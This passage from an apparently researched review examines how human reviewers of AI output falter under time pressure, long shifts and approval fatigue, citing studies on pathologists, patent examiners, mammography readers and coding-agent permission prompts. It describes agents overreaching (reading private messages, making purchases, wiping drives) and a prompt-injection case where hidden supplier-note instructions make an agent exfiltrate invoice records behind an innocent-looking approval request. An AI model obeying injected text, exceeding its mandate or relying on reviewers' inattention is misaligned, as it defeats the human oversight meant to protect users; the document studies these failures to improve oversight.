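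People's confidence in their first answer made a larger difference. Those who had called it a guess switched to the system's verdict in about 30% of trials, compared with 7% of trials for those who had felt certain. The rates were almost the same when the system was wrong. So if haste makes reviewers less sure of their own views, the AI may sway them more easily, even when it is wrong.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

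In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 professionals, 25 of them pathologists, did a task from their own work. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged them again after a two-week break with estimates from a working AI. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants judged half of the images under a 10-second countdown.

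The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because 25% is the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI (7%), a participant who had been right alone was wrong, as was the AI. In 29 others, a participant who had been wrong alone was right with the AI. The estimates still improved on average, from about 14 percentage points away from the true figure to 12.

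Participants abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each. With so few cases, the experiment could not rule out a real increase of about 4 percentage points.

When participants made this error, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. But the 19 errors in each condition varied widely in size, and the 8.4-point difference between the averages has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

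The best evidence for an effect of time pressure is that participants' final estimates depended more on the AI's estimates when there was a countdown. The researchers predicted each final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's. The participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41 without the countdown, compared with 0.50 and 0.48 with it. A second measure of reliance also rose with the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer.

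Greater reliance on the AI would explain these changes, but so could noisier judgments. A hurried first estimate is less predictive of the same person's estimate two weeks later, so its weight might fall even if the person never saw the AI's answer. The AI's weight could then rise, because its estimate contains information about the same tissue. Some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary changes of mind between the two sittings. A group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how much of this happens anyway.

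The researchers also note that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist with a full tray can spend longer on a difficult slide and make up the time on easy ones, but participants in the experiment could not.

### Confidence under pressure

A hurried reviewer could limit errors by setting aside the items she feels unsure about, but only if haste doesn't distort her confidence. Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012), in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, tested 63 student nurses and 34 experienced nurses in a mock hospital room with a computerised patient simulator. The nurses saw the vital signs of 25 patients, judged whether each was at risk of a critical event such as cardiac arrest, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They had 20 seconds per patient for the first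 12 and no time limit for the other 13.

Time pressure did not detectably affect accuracy. It raised the nurses' confidence on easy cases and lowered it on hard ones. The hard cases were those where a standard warning score did not match the real patient's outcome. This pattern would help a reviewer decide which items deserve more time. But the timed cases always came first, so practice or differences between the two sets of patients could have caused the confidence pattern. Twenty seconds may also have been enough to take in five vital signs.

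The nurses were still overconfident on hard cases, so a reviewer who asks for more time only when she feels unsure would fail to ask for it on some items that need it. Giving the hurried work to senior staff might not help either. The experienced nurses were more confident than the students (80 versus 73), but both groups were right about 74% of the time.

### Patent examiners who get fewer hours

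The best evidence that time pressure tilts reviewers toward approval comes from patent examination, where people have hours per item and no AI recommends an answer. An examiner at the US Patent Office reads an application, searches for earlier inventions and decides whether the law allows a patent. The office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the pay grades. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study what happens when the same examiner gets less time. They analysed more than a million applications decided by about 9,000 examiners between 2002 and 2012.

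The table shows the hours allowed in a complex field (artificial intelligence) and a simple one (compound tools). The last two columns show how many percentage points an examiner's grant rate rose relative to the lowest grade in the table.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate, same examiner | Rise after also adjusting for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
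| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

As an examiner's time was roughly halved, the grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. The average across all applications was 68%. Frakes and Wasserman give several reasons to think that the loss of time caused the rise:

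- Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners do not simply receive better ones.
- The comparison follows the same examiners through their careers, so a difference between lenient and strict people can't explain it.
- Examiners reach each grade after different lengths of service. Their grant rates jump on promotion and eventually fall if they stay in the same grade, which is the opposite of what growing laxity would produce.
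- Examiners also get pay rises within a grade, without losing time, and these do not bring the same jumps.

Promotion could still change examiners in other ways. The two highest promotions in the table also give examiners more authority to sign decisions without a colleague's review, which might make them more lenient. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which didn't change supervision. The estimates for the lowest grades are less certain because most examiners leave those grades within a year, so separating the effects of time and experience depends on the few who stay longer.

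The extra grants are probably a problem, because other results make it unlikely that junior examiners had been rejecting too many good applications. After promotions that gave them less time per application, examiners contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in a patent, which suggests that they searched less. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because examiners often have to combine several earlier documents. The European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application, were less likely to grant patents for the same inventions.

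Haste biases these decisions toward approval, rather than only making them less consistent, because the law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless she can state a reason to refuse it. If she runs out of time before finding one, the applicant gets the patent. Frakes and Wasserman considered whether hurried examiners might write vague rejections instead, but thought it unlikely because even a weak rejection takes longer to write than an approval, and the applicant's reply creates more work.

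In AI review, as in patent examination, approving often takes less work than rejecting. A reviewer can approve a draft with one click, but she usually has to say what is wrong to reject it. If she loses half her time, the patent results suggest she will approve a larger share of drafts, even if she trusts the AI no more than before. The effect may differ in size, since an examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application and a reviewer may spend two minutes on a draft.

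*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the patent finding to fields where anyone can submit AI-assisted work, such as courts, academic journals and patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, which the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. If the submissions need more checking time than reviewers have, reviewers must skip some or check each one less thoroughly. In Naito's model, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling reviewing capacity once delays this shortfall by only 2.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption, and the argument applies less to a hospital that controls its own caseload.

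### Quotas and pay per item

The Patent Office enforces its time allowances through a quota, which it monitors every two weeks and at the end of each quarter. The promotion study therefore also suggests that a tighter quota leads to more approvals when approving is the quickest way to finish an item. A junior examiner quoted in a 2010 report for the office said of the pressure, "I'm essentially fighting for my life." That year, the office added two hours to the time allowed for every application.

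A quota does not always favour approval. If a reviewer can meet it by escalating alerts to a colleague without explanation, but must write a justification to dismiss one, time pressure should lead her to escalate more. The two-boundary model can't predict this because it assumes that both answers take the same time to carry out after the reviewer decides.

It is less clear whether paying reviewers per item has the same effect. Per-item pay would reward fast approval much like a quota does, and would keep doing so after the reviewer had met any target. In the patent study, the rules for bonuses and overtime stayed the same when examiners were promoted, which helps to isolate the effect of time but means the study did not test the effect of payment.

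## Does a reviewer's attention decline over a shift?

A reviewer with no quota and enough time for every item may still catch fewer defects late in a shift. Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the 1940s, mostly in people who watch a display for faint, rare signals. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching came from this work, but it may not apply to reviewers who read AI drafts at their own pace.

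### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that Norman Mackworth began investigating in 1943 why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He devised a task that kept only the monotony of the work. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step per second. Now and then it skipped a step, which the watcher had to report. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, so about 1 movement in 100 was a signal.

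Watchers missed many more skips after the first 30 minutes, and their performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. Those who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) adds that telling watchers how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline. It describes another early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

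Urging people to pay attention has had mixed results. Klein and Feltmate write that telling watchers to be especially attentive had no effect. But in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes one group who watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. The message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a "danger zone". The experimenters had warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference. Klein and Feltmate count the telephone call as an interruption, and the ringing may have helped more than the encouragement. An instruction given in advance, such as "please review every item carefully", is more like the danger-zone warning than the call.

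### Less able to see defects, or less willing to report them?

A falling catch rate can reflect lower sensitivity (d′) or a stricter criterion (c). The formulas for the two are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the catch rate and F is the false rejection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive c means the person leans towards approving.

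Suppose a reviewer's catch rate falls from 85% to 70% during a shift. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| Later, if she wants more evidence | 70% | 1.6% | 2.7 | 0.81 |
| Later, if she discriminates less well | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Later, if she approves 18% of items without looking | 70% | 4.1% | 2.3 | 0.61 |

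Only the criterion changes in the second row. In the third row, sensitivity drops and the criterion also rises, even though the reviewer rejects as many sound items as before. This happens because c measures her cut-off from the midpoint between sound and defective items, and that midpoint shifts when defects become harder to recognise. The last row illustrates Klein and Feltmate's warning that a reviewer who stops attending for part of a session will appear in these formulas to have become both less sensitive and stricter, even though she judges the items she does look at as well as ever.

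Each case needs a different remedy. If the criterion has moved, the reviewer can still see the defects, and asking her to send back anything doubtful could restore the 85% catch rate at the original 5% false rejection rate. If her sensitivity has fallen to 2.2, she could get back to 85% only by rejecting about 13% of the sound items, or about 15 more of the 196 in a shift than she rejected before. It would make more sense to let her rest or to make the defects easier to see. If she is skipping items, neither a looser criterion nor a clearer display will help until she starts reading them again.

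### What actually changes?

Since 1963, researchers have disagreed about whether people keeping watch become less able to detect signals over time or only less willing to report them. That year, two teams applied signal detection theory to vigilance. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a co-author found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from noise, fell. In the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman tried to reconcile such results by arguing that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found declines in sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks.

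Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these declines were artefacts. Most people in vigilance experiments raise almost no false alarms. If they become stricter about what counts as a target, their detections fall but their false alarms barely can, so their calculated sensitivity drops. To test this, the researchers had people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged creatures. One group's stream also included lures, the names of creatures without four legs. Both groups appeared to lose sensitivity when the researchers counted all the words, but comparing the targets with the lures alone showed that only the criterion had changed.

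Klein and Feltmate think this argument goes too far because it ignores much of the older literature. They reject the view that sensitivity never declines. But the measurement problem is real and would affect any organisation that calculated d′ for reviewers who hardly ever reject sound work. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, also warn that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms for reliable estimates.

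Newer experiments vary the strength of the signal. A person who has become stricter misses more weak signals, whereas someone whose attention lapses also misses some obvious ones. The first study to use this method for the vigilance decrement found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies found consistent evidence only for the stricter criterion and the lapses. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a 2026 experiment by McCarley and colleagues that again found no change in sensitivity. On balance, recent evidence therefore favours stricter criteria and lapses over lower sensitivity, at least in laboratory tasks.

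### Why does it happen?

One long-standing theory is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. This would help explain why people find vigilance tasks surprisingly hard work, why their performance tends to fall faster when events come faster, and why Mackworth's watchers recovered after a rest. The theory does not explain as well why a telephone call sharply improved a watcher's performance, since a call should not restore a depleted resource.

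Other researchers blame monotony. They argue that a repetitive task demands so little that people begin to respond automatically and think about something else. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, cite findings that performance declines more on more monotonous tasks and among more absent-minded people. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe new experiments in which people's minds wandered more as their performance fell, and greater motivation and interest reduced both changes. These results also fit a third explanation, that people keep weighing the task against other uses of their attention and gradually find the alternatives more worthwhile.

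One theory holds that paying attention to a dull task takes effort, and that people's minds wander as their ability to make that effort declines. Gartenberg and colleagues tested a version of this theory with 57 students who watched pairs of letters for 40 minutes while a camera tracked their eyes. Over the session, the students took longer to look from one letter to the other, and longer to respond after they had looked at both. The researchers attribute the delays to very brief interruptions in thinking that become more frequent over time, but tired students might have slowed down for other reasons.

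The simplest explanation is that watchers stop paying attention. In 1963, Jerison and Pickett suggested that a watcher repeatedly decides whether to attend to the display. A watcher who doesn't may turn her head, close her eyes, or keep looking at the screen while thinking about something else. The lapses in the newer experiments are good evidence that something like this happens, although a missed signal doesn't show whether the watcher had stopped looking or only stopped concentrating.

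Klein and Feltmate describe a theory that, unlike these, directly explains why the criterion becomes stricter. According to this theory, watchers overestimate at first how common signals are, so they report signals too often. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer, and both their detections and their false alarms drop. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this idea. If it is right, part of the decline comes from learning about the task, and even a fully rested person would show that part.

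The recent reviews agree that no single theory explains all the findings. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) tested 123 people who watched for targets while doing a driving-like task for about 12 minutes. It found some support for explanations based on overload, underload and shifting priorities.

### Brief signals and items that wait

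People watching Mackworth's clock had only a moment to notice each skip of the hand, and they missed it if their minds wandered. A draft report stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose mind wanders during a paragraph can reread it, provided she notices that she took nothing in. By 1971, Broadbent had concluded that detections do not decline over time when signals stay visible.

The pace also differs, since the pointer moved 7,200 times in two hours, while a reviewer might see 200 items in a whole shift. Part of the decline in laboratory tasks may also come from people responding more slowly, which matters less without a deadline. In the letter experiment, performance fell more steeply on the task that relied on memory than on the other task only when the researchers counted slow responses as misses.

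Some AI review is closer to Mackworth's task. For example, a person watching an AI agent work live may have only a short time to stop it before it deletes the wrong file. But most reviewers decide when to open and close each item, so evidence from self-paced work is a better guide to whether their attention will decline over a shift.

### A trial with 1.2 million women

The largest test comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Both usually work through a batch in the same order, so if attention fades towards the end, both will be at their worst for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether reversing the order for one reader would help, since at least one reader would then be fresh for each woman.

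The trial involved 46 screening centres, 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. For each batch, software randomly chose whether the two readers worked in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. The researchers had designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points. Using opposite orders also made no detectable difference to how often the readers disagreed.

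Between the first and fortieth cases in a batch, the share of women whom individual readers wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, but the readers' cancer detection rate barely changed. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the sessions may have been too short for a decline to appear.

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at longer sessions in the same data. They followed readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most readers over two hours. They also counted cancers found in the three years after screening to estimate how many the readers had missed.

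| Cases since the last break | Share of women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.7% | 74 seconds |
| 100 | 3.7% | 61 seconds |
| 200 | 3.2% | 55 seconds |

As readers worked through a batch, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant fall in the cancers they detected. This happened whether they read the batch forwards or backwards, so differences between the women at each end of the batch can't explain it. The researchers concluded that readers had become stricter about whom to recall, while their sensitivity had not changed. Readers recalled more women again after a break, especially a long one.

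An observational study of 610,104 women in Norway had similar results, although radiologists there did detect slightly fewer cancers as a session went on. Over the first 100 cases, detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. The British estimate, compounded over 100 cases, is a fall in detections of about 4%, although the uncertainty includes no change. British recalls fell by 21%. Both sets of figures are consistent with readers requiring stronger evidence to recall a woman as the session goes on, which avoids many false alarms for each additional cancer missed.

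How many catches a reviewer loses in exchange for fewer false rejections depends on how readily she rejected items at the start. In the earlier example, a reviewer who tightened her criterion enough to cut false rejections from 5% to 1.6% lost 15 percentage points of her catch rate. Suppose an equally sensitive colleague starts the shift by rejecting 20% of sound items. If she tightens by the same amount, her catch rate falls only from 97% to 91%, because most of the items she stops rejecting are sound ones she only weakly suspected. Mammogram readers also reject readily, recalling several healthy women for every one with cancer. A reviewer of AI output who rejects only what is plainly wrong has fewer weak suspicions to give up, so the same drift would lower her catch rate more.

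The readers also chose when to stop. A tired reader could end a session at case 60, and the study then has no record of how she would have read case 150. The researchers found the same fall in recalls and reading times when they compared sessions of similar minimum length, but that comparison can't show what would happen if an employer made everyone continue. They therefore recommend that experts be free to read up to 200 cases, with breaks when they choose.

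### Busy queues and long days

European rules require airport screeners to stop inspecting X-ray images after 20 minutes, a limit that probably derives from vigilance research. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues had 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to an hour without a break. Screeners could stop earlier if they felt tired, and sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. The researchers measured detection with the airport's own system, which projects images of fictional threats onto images of real bags.

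Screeners' catch rate held steady when they handled a low or average number of bags per minute. When the load was high, they sped up and caught fewer threats as the session went on. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern. Above 5.4 images a minute, the catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Time on the task may therefore do the most harm when the queue prevents people from slowing down. But both studies measured load by how many images a screener got through, so they would also have counted a screener who rushed for her own reasons as having a heavy load.

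The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes two studies of whole shifts. Ruutiainen and colleagues compared ten trainee radiologists' first readings of 8,062 images with the final readings. The trainees were working more than ten hours in a row. Major discrepancies, which could have affected patients, occurred in 2% of reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues analysed 2.9 million examinations and found more major discrepancies on longer shifts, on busier shifts and later in a shift.

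These results don't conflict with the mammography findings, since someone can read steadily for two hours and still be worn out after ten. They are harder to interpret, though, because the cases weren't randomly assigned to early or late hours, and the late ones may have been more difficult. A discrepancy can also be either a missed finding or a false alarm, so we can't tell from the figures whether tired radiologists missed more findings or made more mistakes of both kinds.

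### Judges before a break

The most famous evidence that people's decisions change during a session comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole judges. Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that the judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a food break. Many people took this as proof of *decision fatigue*, the idea that making repeated decisions wears people down until they fall back on the easiest answer, which for a parole judge is to deny parole.

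Critics objected that the cases did not come up in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that much of the drop could also come from how judges scheduled cases. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would seem to become harsher as the break approached. The British mammography researchers, unlike those who studied the court, had reversed the order of cases at random, so they could rule it out as an explanation. Even if decision fatigue is real, it should make most reviewers of AI output more lenient, because their easiest answer is usually to approve.

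### Whole shifts of AI review

Experiments on AI review have mostly been short, so they provide little evidence about a full working day. The physicians who used ChatGPT in Pakistan, for example, worked for 75 minutes. None of the experiments described earlier compared a reviewer's first hour with her seventh. The long-shift studies of radiologists and the mammography trial measured real work, but did not test people checking an AI's output. Any estimate of how much a reviewer's catch rate falls between morning and late afternoon would therefore be a guess.

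The AI could worsen or lessen any decline. Checking a report that the AI drafted is more monotonous than writing one, which should encourage mind-wandering, and a good tool also makes defects rarer. But a reviewer who spends less effort on each item may have more energy left at the end of the day.

A reviewer who has seen 150 good drafts since morning may check the next one less closely because she is tired or because the good drafts have led her to trust the AI. A break should reduce her tiredness without changing what she has learned about the AI, so an experimenter could compare the share of errors she catches just before and just after one. The comparison would need care, because the mammogram readers were more willing to recall women after their breaks, although there is no sign that they had been missing more cancers beforehand.

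## What happens when one person must approve hundreds of requests or alerts?

A reviewer who has learned over several months that almost every request is harmless can fall into the habit of clicking "Approve" without reading. This is called *approval fatigue*. A night's sleep should restore a reviewer who is tired after a long shift, but it won't break this habit. Approval fatigue has become a problem with AI agents, some of which ask permission before every command they run. Analysts who clear alerts face a similar problem when nearly every alert is false.

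### Warnings that people stop seeing

Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated stimulus *habituation*, and it can begin quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) describes scans of people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply after the second exposure and fell further with later ones. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that the pattern held over a five-day working week. In a three-week experiment reported in *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), users heeded permission warnings much less by the end.

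At least part of the decline in adherence during the three-week experiment seems to come from seeing the same warning again and again. Adherence fell much more slowly among users whose warnings kept changing in appearance. People may also ignore a warning because it is usually wrong, but that can't explain this difference, since a new appearance doesn't make a warning more likely to be right.

Some warnings still work despite habituation. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to real users. People clicked through a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, the encryption that protects passwords and payments. They clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users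 ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013). The researchers thought that users were either ignoring valid warnings or had grown tired of seeing so many invalid ones.

Hospitals have the same problem with bedside monitors and call it *alarm fatigue*. A nurse who hears alarms all day for loose sensors and patients turning over may be slow to respond when a patient's heart is failing.

### What can a 93% approval rate mean?

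Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. For most of its history, it asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Many readers would take that figure as proof of approval fatigue, which the company describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

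A careful reviewer and one who reads nothing could have the same approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are bad. One reviewer reads them all, catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones, so approves about 93% overall. Another reads nothing and approves 93% of requests at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random clicker |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests stopped (of 50) | 40 | 3 or 4 |
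| Good requests rejected (of 950) | 28 or 29 | 66 or 67 |
| Share of all requests approved | 93% | 93% |

We need to know how many requests were bad before we can use an approval rate to calculate the largest share of them that users could have caught. By August 2026, the approval rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At that rate, users reject 30 of every 1,000 requests, so if 50 were bad, they approved at least 20 bad ones. If only one was bad, they may have caught it. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent made fewer bad requests.

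Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. However, a user can reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as preferring a different design. People can also read a plan and argue with it, which isn't true of many commands.

Neither approval rate includes people who have stopped answering prompts. In the August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer's operating system.

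### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

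About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits habituation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster throughout. Most testers approved the command even when they saw it early, and they may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their own work.

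Anthropic did not publish how often the testers rejected harmless prompts. If that rate was about 3%, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts in general, then after 50 prompts the testers were barely more likely to reject a dangerous command than a safe one (in signal detection terms, their sensitivity was close to zero).

The experiment probably overstates how careless people are with their own work. The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk, so they had less reason to read the prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check.

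### Do reviewers of AI code become more lenient?

Records of real work cover a longer period. Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a *pull request*, which someone else reviews before the change is added. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. It compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

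| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, so the later ones were not obviously easier to check.

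The number of comments may also have dropped because the agents' code improved, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. Reviewers comment mainly when they find something wrong, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. Yu and colleagues argue that the drop points to habituation, because people who had sensibly come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. This argument is weak, because in the stopping model a reviewer who correctly believes that defects have become rarer should stop sooner.

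A better argument is that approvals followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the calendar date. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to assign tasks that agents do well. Counting how many approved changes later needed repair would be more informative than counting comments.

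### Prompts that don't show the danger

Even a person who reads every approval request can approve something harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

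In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. People who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions approved 32.5%. Lack of information probably explains most of this gap, because 12 requests are hardly enough for approval to become a habit, and unsafe requests were as common as safe ones.

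Better information takes longer to read, though. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 39 seconds with the log. At 200 requests a day, that adds up to about 55 minutes with the prompt and more than two hours with the log. A user who needs the log to judge requests properly may therefore have the least time to read it when an agent sends the most requests.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found both problems in 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. The reports ranged from security flaws that had not yet hurt anyone to agents that wiped whole drives. User review played a part in 105 of them:

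- In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking.
- In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

The counts overlap because some reports involved both problems. In the first group, usually no prompt appeared, so the user had not overlooked anything. Zhong and colleagues attribute the choice to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

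About 28% of the reports (80 of 290) involved automatic approval, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks. If other agents' users behave similarly, this is about the share we would expect if automatic approval made no difference to the risk. Public reports can't settle whether it caused much of the damage, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

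Experienced users tend to stop approving requests one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (9% against 5%), so some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they had little control over.

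*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than it has under the organisation's policy. A bank that believes a person checks each step may give the agent access it would never give an unsupervised program.

### How programmers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, since people may not notice the change or like to admit it.

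One interviewee complained that reading each request defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something." Another said there were too many requests to go through. Some AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues also described approving commands without examining them, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness.

In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they looked more closely at unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to ration attention if dangerous requests look different from safe ones. It would work for a request to delete a folder, but not for the report.csv request, which a busy user would probably treat as routine.

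### Approving what one's own rules flagged

An experiment from August 2026 suggests that people who see fewer approval prompts don't always check them better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

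One group approved or denied each action. In the second, a model let 8 harmless actions through and asked the participant about the other 10. People in the third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided what needed approval | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | Overreaching actions carried out |
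|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a prompt for every action) | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| A model | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

The rules could have stopped the overreach in advance, but people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most of the overreaching actions reached them as prompts, which they usually approved. Of the 148 overreaching actions carried out in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

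The approval rate is high partly because of who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private data, for example, did not see prompts about it, so those who did were probably more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain the last column, which counts everyone's actions, including those the "never" rules blocked. The gap there between the rule-writers and the people who saw every prompt was still 20 percentage points.

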